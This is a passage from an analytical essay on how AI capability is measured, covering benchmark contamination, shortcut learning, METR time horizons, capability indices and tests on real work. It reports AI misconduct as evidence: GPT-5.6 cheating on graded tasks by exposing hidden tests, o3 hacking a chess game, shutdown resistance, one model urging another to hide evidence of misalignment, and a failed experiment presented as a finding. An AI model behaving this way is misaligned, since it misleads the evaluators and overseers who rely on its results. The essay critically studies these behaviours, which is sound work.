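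The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. Even these models had learned something that carried over to new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of them.

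By November 2026, at least one model could recite much of the GSM8K test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have not had the later training that turns models into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests with their correct answers, though none of those questions was in the prompt. In one case it reproduced a typing error from the original. It recited 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems in full, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

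*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculates each model's score with every recited problem marked wrong, which cuts ERNIE's result on GSM8K from 91% to 17%. The lower score is an unreliable measure of ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. The published figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the recited problems correctly and roughly 86% of the others. That difference is much smaller than the drop from 91% to 17%, though the 86% may also be inflated, since the model could have trained on problems that it didn't recite. Testing it on new problems would measure its ability better.

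Contamination affects harder tests as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on a set of 500 real software bugs. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

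The same benchmark also underrated models. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 59% of them. Some of the tests rejected any fix that did not use a particular function name, which the instructions never mentioned. With about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks nearly impossible, a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. A score close to 100% would therefore have been better evidence of contamination than of skill. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

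### Shortcuts

A system can also succeed by using a pattern in the questions that has little to do with the ability under test. New questions of the same kind won't expose such a shortcut, because it will work on them too.

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a test called HANS for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard data for this task, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails on a pair like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the first sentence contains every word of the second but doesn't imply it. In HANS, the shortcut gives the right answer for half the items and the wrong answer for the rest. Models that had done well on the standard test, including BERT, were nearly always right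 where the shortcut worked and usually wrong where it didn't.

The mix of questions determines how much a shortcut can raise a score. If word overlap gives the right answer on 90% of a test's items, a program that only compares words will score 90%. On a balanced set, the same program will score 50%, no better than chance.

Psychologists have had similar trouble testing infants. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who behave well towards others. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the babies chose each puppet about equally often. The original team objected that the new scenes differed in other ways.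 In 2024 a repeat across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks this kind of hostile checking is too rare in AI research. One reason may be that it is slow, since in this case it took 17 years.

### Cheating on the test environment

An agent that can run code can also pass a test by cheating, which METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

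METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating.

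| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and it is right not to choose one. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, when it may not have tried. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for programming it never did. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most when estimating a long time horizon.

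METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. That is plausible, but OpenAI supplied those scores, and METR didn't check them for cheating. It would be better to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. The cheating is also evidence of a different ability. Just as Hans had a skill that nobody had thought to test, a model that can find hidden source code has a skill that matters for computer security.

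### Overattribution in safety research

Safety researchers test for behaviour such as deception, which is hard to describe without mentioning a mind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Admirers thought she had invented a phrase, but she may just have been naming the water and then the bird.

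The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to prove that apes could learn language, recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find the same reliance on anecdote in research on scheming. Many people have heard that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind, but it is less well known that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, models "strategically" gave wrong answers after being told to, which mainly shows that they follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that OpenAI's o3 hacked a chess program, because it tried to rewrite the board in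 74% of games. But they object that the same study counted unexpected moves as hacks, since such moves may just be mistakes.

Some critics go further and hold that behaviour is no evidence of a general mental ability unless there is also a theoretical reason to expect that ability. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, agrees that people see minds too readily but proves that this rule has an absurd consequence. Suppose the theoretical reason is a link between a system's words and the world, which Bender and Koller thought a text-only system must lack. An observer might then give these chances, invented for illustration, that a system understands language:

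| | Answers questions well | Answers questions badly |
|---|---|---|
| Has the link | 90% | 60% |
| Lacks the link | 30% | 10% |

Under the rule, the answers alone must not change the observer's overall estimate of, say, 40%. After good answers, the estimate stays at 40% only if the observer thinks there is a 1 in 6 chance that the system has the link between its words and the world, since 90% × 1/6 + 30% × 5/6 = 40%. After bad answers, the chance has to be 60%, since 60% × 0.6 + 10% × 0.4 = 40%. The observer would therefore have to become more confident that a system has the link each time it failed to answer a question, even though, as Rushing points out, a rubbish bin fails every time.

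Rushing also rejects a milder rule that behaviour is always very weak evidence, but here the argument is less decisive. A sceptic doesn't need a general rule, because good answers are weak evidence when memorised text would produce them just as often, and stronger evidence once a control has ruled that out. Rushing similarly advises weighing behaviour by the best theories of what could have produced it, and revising those theories when a system does something they didn't predict.

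Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran some of the missing controls for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers on other subjects. When they scored the same answers with different automated judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but unusual opinions about art and style, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A 6% rate after training on harmful data would therefore be almost no higher than the rate after training on data that was only unusual. Probes meant to detect deception in a network's activity often responded to sarcasm, or to a deceptive line that the model had only been asked to translate.

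### Harm without a mental state

An obvious reply is that a dangerous act is dangerous whatever caused it. If an agent overwrites its shutdown command, its operator can't stop it, whether the agent "wanted" to survive, misread the instruction or was imitating a science-fiction story. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. That is a fair point about character, but an agent that plays a blackmailer can send a real threat if it has access to a real email account. METR's report mentions incidents at OpenAI in which a model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Overseers who lost that evidence would be worse off even if "conceal" was the wrong word for what the model did.

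Gupta and colleagues allow for this reply. They distinguish evidence of what a model does, what its behaviour causes, and why the behaviour occurs. Researchers can show that a behaviour reliably causes harm in realistic conditions without making any claim about intent. They also accept that observed behaviour alone can justify monitoring, and acknowledge that calls for more evidence have delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues object only when researchers describe uncertain evidence as settled.

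The cause still matters for predicting when the behaviour will happen again. Investigators who re-examined one study of shutdown resistance traced much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. If they are right, clearer instructions should prevent much of it. A model that resisted just as often under clear instructions would be a more serious problem. Testers can find out which is true by rewriting the instructions, without deciding whether the model has a survival instinct.

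### Controls that separate ability from imitation

Using new questions is the simplest protection against memorised answers, but the protection doesn't last. Zhang and colleagues kept their problems private but had to send them to the companies whose models they were testing, so they held a few back in case the rest leaked.

Altered questions can also expose shortcuts, provided the changes don't make the task harder. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 GSM8K problems, changed the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. The models generally did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that they lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They couldn't treat the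 50 versions of a problem as independent, because a model that fails one version will probably fail the others too. The altered problems also contained larger numbers, and after accounting for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original problems, but the evidence was too weak to support a general conclusion about reasoning. Enthusiasts make the opposite error when they infer general reasoning ability from success at school maths.

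Newer models seem to cope better with such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways and found that the stronger models largely coped with changes of wording and format. Only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when the problems contained irrelevant material. Changes to harder tasks can still lower scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in October 2026, solved 83.8% of a set of 89 coding tasks but 68.0% after the requirements or starting code had changed. The model may have been familiar with the original tasks, or the new versions may be harder.

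Reading transcripts can help decide between such explanations. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while fixing a bug, wrote about a setting that the task never mentioned and roughly when it was added to the software. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what looked like hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. Those counts came from an automated judge, and some of the "hidden" rules may be general knowledge, such as the normal singing range of each voice in a four-part chorale, which is in any harmony textbook. An earlier study offers stronger evidence, because the model kept following a hidden rule after the researchers edited the task to contradict it.

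A human baseline can show whether the new questions are harder than the old ones, as long as people do both sets under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 people 15 minutes on each set and paid them by the number of problems they solved. The participants solved an average of 4.07 original problems and 4.36 new ones, so greater difficulty could not explain the models' lower scores on the new set. Only 32% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared models with people. Without such a comparison, a lower score on altered questions may reflect either a weakness in the model or harder questions.

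## Scales built from tasks instead of a definition

Because different definitions of intelligence lead people to conflicting judgments of the same system, some AI safety researchers advise using "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence" when discussing catastrophic risk. Listeners often associate "intelligence" with consciousness, or dismiss the whole subject because nobody can define the word. The main argument for concern can be made without it. The argument is that companies are on course to build systems that can do most things, and that such systems could overpower people.

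One drawback of the word "capabilities" is that it can suggest developers choose each ability separately and could simply leave out deception. But a program that learns chess may learn to feint as part of playing well, and a broadly capable system could learn to deceive in a similar way. Changing the word also doesn't provide a way to compare systems. To say that one system is more capable than another, people need a scale, and researchers have built several from tasks without first defining intelligence.

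### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The best known of these scales is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task.
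2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a computer checks the results.
3. METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the human time.

If t is the human time for a task, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. Rearranging it gives the length of task at which the agent succeeds at any other rate p:

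t(p) = h × [(1 − p)/p]^(1/β)

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, since most of the tasks involve software and the people who did them had little background knowledge of the project. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers.

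The 50% figure can also mislead because it doesn't show whether an agent succeeds every time at half the tasks and never at the others, or has an even chance at each one. GPT-5's results fell between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks were which could do much better than 50% by choosing which ones to give it.

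### How the success rate changes the headline

According to METR figures relayed by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two numbers determine the curve, with β at about 0.8, so the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate. The table compares GPT-5 with an invented model that has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes.

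| Success rate | GPT-5 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 12 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 95% (calculated) | 3.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| 99% (calculated) | 29 seconds | 19 seconds |

At a 50% success rate, the invented model's horizon is more than five times as long as GPT-5's. At 95% it is only about 1.4 times as long, and at 99% it is shorter, because the invented model's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Someone who can easily check every answer could reasonably use the 50% figure. The cooperative in the invented case might want its ledger right nineteen times in twenty, so it would need the 95% figure for accounting work. If its board heard only "12 hours", it would expect far too much of the system, while a programmer who heard only "19 seconds" might never try the system on long jobs whose results a computer can check.

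The calculated rows are rough, because they assume that the curve keeps its shape far from the two points used to calculate it. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If the scoring wrongly rejected every answer to two tasks in a hundred, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

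*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and roughly followed METR's assumption elsewhere. If this holds for GPT-5, it would do barely better on two-minute tasks than on 25-minute ones, and its 95% horizon would be under two minutes. It also means that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

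### The people behind the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human times are too unreliable to support any meaningful conclusion. Most of the tasks in the original study came from a set called HCAST. METR used 286 successful human attempts at 97 of these tasks, or about three per task. It recruited the participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers could earn more, although it also offered bonuses for speed and success.

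METR also tried tasks from its own software. Its engineers, who knew the code, finished them 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders. At that rate, a task rated at five hours might take someone who knows the code between 17 minutes and an hour.

METR agrees that its time estimates are probably longer than an expert would need. Whether that is a flaw depends on the comparison. A firm that normally hires freelancers should care how long a newcomer takes, while a firm that might replace its own maintainers should care how long those maintainers take. More data would make either estimate more precise, but the firm would still have to choose which one to use.

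Witkin also objects that METR's error bars leave out uncertainty about the human times, which he expects to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler (2026) added that uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the error bars for the horizons grew by only 14%. The best horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Not all the biases favour AI. METR's method ignores failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

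The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects every task equally cancels out. If all the human times were three times too long, every horizon would be too, but horizons would still double just as often. The trend would change if the error grew with the length of the task, and Witkin suspects that specialists would save the most time on long tasks. Suppose the correct time is proportional to the recorded time raised to the power 0.8. Each doubling of the recorded horizon would then multiply the correct one by only 2^0.8, about 1.74, and a doubling time of four months would become five. Stronger participants may also have done the harder tasks, which would probably make progress look slower than it was, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

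Witkin's conclusion goes too far. METR's graph is good evidence that AI agents have improved quickly at software tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence that a particular model can do, say, five hours of a programmer's work.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Psychologists who design exams can measure difficulty without timing anyone. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people taking them from the same set of results. In a common version, the probability that someone with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

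P = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

where a describes how sharply the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. In item response theory, a computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the predicted results match the real ones as closely as possible.

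This makes it possible to compare systems that have never taken the same test. Suppose system A scores 88% on an easy test, system B scores 50% on a hard one, and system C scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Let a be 1 and set the difficulty of the easy test at 0. The formula then gives A and C an ability of 2, since 1/(1 + e^−2) is 88%. C's score on the hard test implies that the test has a difficulty of 3. B's ability is also 3, because a system scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. B is therefore more able than A despite its lower score, and the formula predicts that B would score about 95% on the easy test.

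Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses this approach to combine many benchmarks into one scale, with benchmarks in place of exam questions. The index can score a new model that hasn't taken every old test, which is useful because leading models now get nearly everything right on many of those tests. It also doesn't need human completion times, so it avoids the disputes about whom METR paid and how.

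However, measuring ability with a single number means assuming that a system that is better at one kind of task will also be better at the others. The scores for two leading models in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* show how a single number can hide differences between kinds of tasks.

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
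| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics index. A company choosing an agent to write software by overall score alone would pick Astra, although Fable 5.1 scored higher on software. The three-point gap might make little difference, depending on the task. But readers who saw only the overall score would tend to underrate Astra at mathematics and overrate it at programming.

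Combining different tests would produce a different ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, compared pairs of systems on long office assignments and rated Astra about 90 Elo points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of that size means Astra would win about 63% of comparisons between the two. But Astra scored lower on presentation quality, so a consultancy that sells polished reports might prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model.

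The scores that go into an index also depend on who runs the test, and no formula for combining benchmarks can remove the resulting differences. Astra scored 69% on Artificial Analysis's own version of AutomationBench, a set of business tasks, but 41.4% in the published result that the AGI Society cited.

### Demand profiles

Item response theory can show that a task is hard, but not what makes it hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) describes each task by its demands. It introduces 18 scales for features such as how much attention a task takes, how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge it needs, and how unusual it is. Each scale has written criteria for levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and a language model uses these criteria to rate each question.

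To profile an AI model, the researchers look at how its success rate falls as the demand on each scale rises. Its ability on that scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Because abilities and demands are on the same scales, people can compare them before giving the model a new task.

In the cooperative's case, suppose that reading an old ledger rates 4 for attention and 1 for understanding what other people want, while drafting a budget that the members will accept rates 2 for attention and 4 for understanding. If the system's abilities are 5 for attention and 3 for understanding, the profile predicts that it will usually read the ledgers successfully and often fail at the budget.

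Zhou and colleagues tested the approach on 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. They trained a program to predict, from a question's demand levels, whether a model would answer it correctly. The program was more accurate than predictors that used the text of the questions, especially on kinds of task and whole benchmarks left out of its training. Success there is the most useful because people usually want forecasts for work that nobody has tested.

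The method still depends on a theory of mental ability. The researchers had to decide to give attention and reasoning separate scales, and the language model that assigns the levels may misjudge what makes a task hard for a machine. For example, it may rate counting letters as trivial because it applies criteria written by people. But if a scale leaves out something important, the predictions will be wrong and researchers can correct the scale, whereas they can't test a definition of intelligence this way.

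### Choosing the tasks

All these methods avoid asking whether a system is intelligent, but someone still has to choose the tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task collection in January, the doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which means horizons grow about seventeenfold in a year rather than tenfold. But the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days. The long-run trend seems fairly robust, while claims about a recent acceleration depend more on which tasks METR includes.

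METR chose tasks that a computer can score, which excludes a lot of ordinary work. According to Witkin, the tasks in the original study also rarely penalized single mistakes and never involved other agents. METR rated most of them for "messiness", meaning how far they shared the awkward features of real work, and no model in that study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now long out of date, but the difference between the tasks and real work matters for anyone who reads the horizon as a forecast about jobs.

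Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data and Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal estimate for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons itself, and any impossible tasks would have lowered the companies' figures. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to use a horizon measured on tidy tasks to forecast messy work.

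### Whether capability has a unit

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to measuring the pace of AI progress at all. Lewis argues that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on a thermometer. Moving from 80% to 90% on a benchmark may take a small improvement or a huge one. Benchmark results can usually rank systems but can't show how much better one is than another.

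In the item response theory formula, adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. So does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every a. Astra's score of 166 is therefore meaningful only in relation to other scores on the same index.

METR's scale has a more familiar unit, because an hour of human work is easy to understand and has a price. But equal steps in human time need not be equal steps in capability, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes suggests. The choice of axis also affects how progress looks. If the best horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours in equal periods, it is growing exponentially, but a plot of the number of doublings goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 in a straight line. Some people may therefore call progress "explosive" and others "steady" based on the same measurements.

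A critic in *How to game the METR plot* goes further, arguing that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. The argument has some merit, because if a test contains tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, each additional task that a model solves will roughly double its horizon. But the trend also requires developers to produce models that solve additional tasks at a regular pace. They did so for six years, and the curve doesn't explain that progress in AI.

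Changing what counts as success can produce an absurd horizon. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so one could define the horizon as the task length at which a model's success rate drops below theirs. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses this definition and gets about 844,000 years. When two success curves fall at nearly the same rate, a tiny change in either can greatly shift the point where they cross. The result is useful mainly as a warning against extending the curves far beyond the tasks anyone has tested.

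Lewis is right that none of these scales measures capability itself, but many decisions don't require such a measure. A firm choosing a coding agent needs to know how often each one succeeds at the firm's kind of work and what its mistakes cost. A claim that AI progress is speeding up does need a unit, and anyone who makes it should name the scale and check whether the claim holds on a different one.

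### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's own scale is running short of tasks that are hard enough. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the collection had only 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because so few tasks remained that the model could not do, a handful of results could change the estimate a lot. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

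Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. METR's January collection had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Cheating by agents also makes the results on some of the longest tasks hard to interpret.

The idea of a long task may stop making sense. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra points out that many real projects lasting months can also be partly split into shorter tasks. A team can divide up a year-long software project, though ten people can't usefully share the debugging of one small fault. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and split larger projects into pieces of that size, their horizon might have no clear upper limit.

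Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team, rather than one person, would need. That would deal with work that a team can split up, but METR would have to time whole teams.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved. Their update to METR's graph added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models by trial and error when a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. This is harder for work such as choosing a research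 direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm.

The new tests suggest that models are weaker at such work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of their proposals useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The METR result would be more informative if its staff had also judged proposals from human researchers without knowing who wrote them, since researchers reject many of each other's ideas too.

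Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed. Tests of judgement make it harder to avoid arguments about definitions. A computer can check whether a program runs, but people have to decide whether a research idea is good, and those who disagree about what good research is will give the same model different scores.

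## Evidence from real work and checkable results

The people who would use a research idea are often its best judges, so some researchers have tested AI systems on their own work, or on work that clients had paid for, and checked whether the results were good enough to use. Judging these results doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Mathematics offers another kind of evidence, because a computer can check a proof regardless of what anyone thinks of the system that found it.

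### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, published a test of whether AI could do its staff's jobs. The test developed from its *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks and the agents failed all of them.

In the new test, six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch scored the results against a rubric listing the requirements it would apply to an employee's work.

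*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it. The models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so 65% does not mean that they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

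In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Human researchers make similar mistakes, as the Apple team did with its longest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. But Epoch would expect an employee to ask why so many runs were blank.

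The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task was sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but it also keeps the average down. Including a twelfth task with a score of 100% would raise an average of 65% on the other 11 to 68%. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the job.

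Epoch tested six models again in November, including the two that then led its Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for an employee. Leading the index therefore did not mean that a model was ready for Epoch's own work.

That same month, the writer Ethan Mollick (2026) judged Fable 5.2 much more favorably in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calling it "almost" AGI. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. From a single request, the model had made a video with a twist ending, and Mollick rated the video at about the level of a human expert. The two verdicts are compatible because Mollick's definition explicitly leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Either verdict alone would mislead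 readers, by leading them to expect too much of the model at Epoch or too little of it on tasks like the video.

### Whether a faulty draft saves time

AI work that fails a rubric can still be useful. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to write a report. If checking an AI's draft takes two hours and repairing it takes three, the employee saves five hours. If the repairs take nine hours, the employee loses an hour. People can be badly wrong about whether AI is saving them time, as METR found in a randomised trial in 2025.

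METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table applies the average results to a task that would take two hours without AI.

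| | Change in time with AI | A two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| What developers expected beforehand | 24% less | 91 minutes |
| What they believed afterwards | 20% less | 96 minutes |
| What METR measured | 19% more | 143 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Because tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, it is unlikely that the developers used AI on harder ones. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time reading code they then threw away. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add.

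The trial measured how much time a particular group of people saved by using particular tools on code they knew well. Many people cited it as proof that AI could not really program, but a model with considerable skill could still slow down a more skilled programmer.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time, developers appeared to work faster with AI. The returning developers took about 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Better tools probably explain part of the change, but METR said in February 2026 that it no longer trusted the experiment's design.

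Developers had become reluctant to work without AI, which was a problem for the trial. Some declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the time overall. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no saving. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR thought that the true saving was probably larger than its estimates and began changing its method.

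Both trials are too old to show how much time the agents of late 2026 save. The gap in the first trial between what developers believed and what was measured may be the more lasting result. Their estimate was off by 39 percentage points, although they had just done the work. This is a reason for caution about surveys in which people estimate their own time savings, including Anthropic's survey of its staff.

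### Freelance projects and professional tasks

A single office offers only a few kinds of work, so other researchers have collected paid work from many occupations. In October 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as product designs and animations. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, far less than the exam scores of the time might have suggested. But those agents were from 2025, and people who quote the figure without its date underrate newer systems in the way Bowman described.

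First scores on a new benchmark can also mislead, because they reflect how hard its designers made it as well as how good the models are. Designers have little use for a new benchmark that current models already pass. In January, *APEX-Agents* (2026) gave agents 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, and the best model succeeded on 24.0% at the first attempt. In June, the best system on Agents' Last Exam also scored 24.0%. In October, Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) reported in *DAYJOB* that Claude Opus 5.5 had passed 24.7% of its attempts at healthcare tasks and 23.9% at finance tasks. These similar scores don't show that AI made no progress in ten months, because the three benchmarks contain different tasks.

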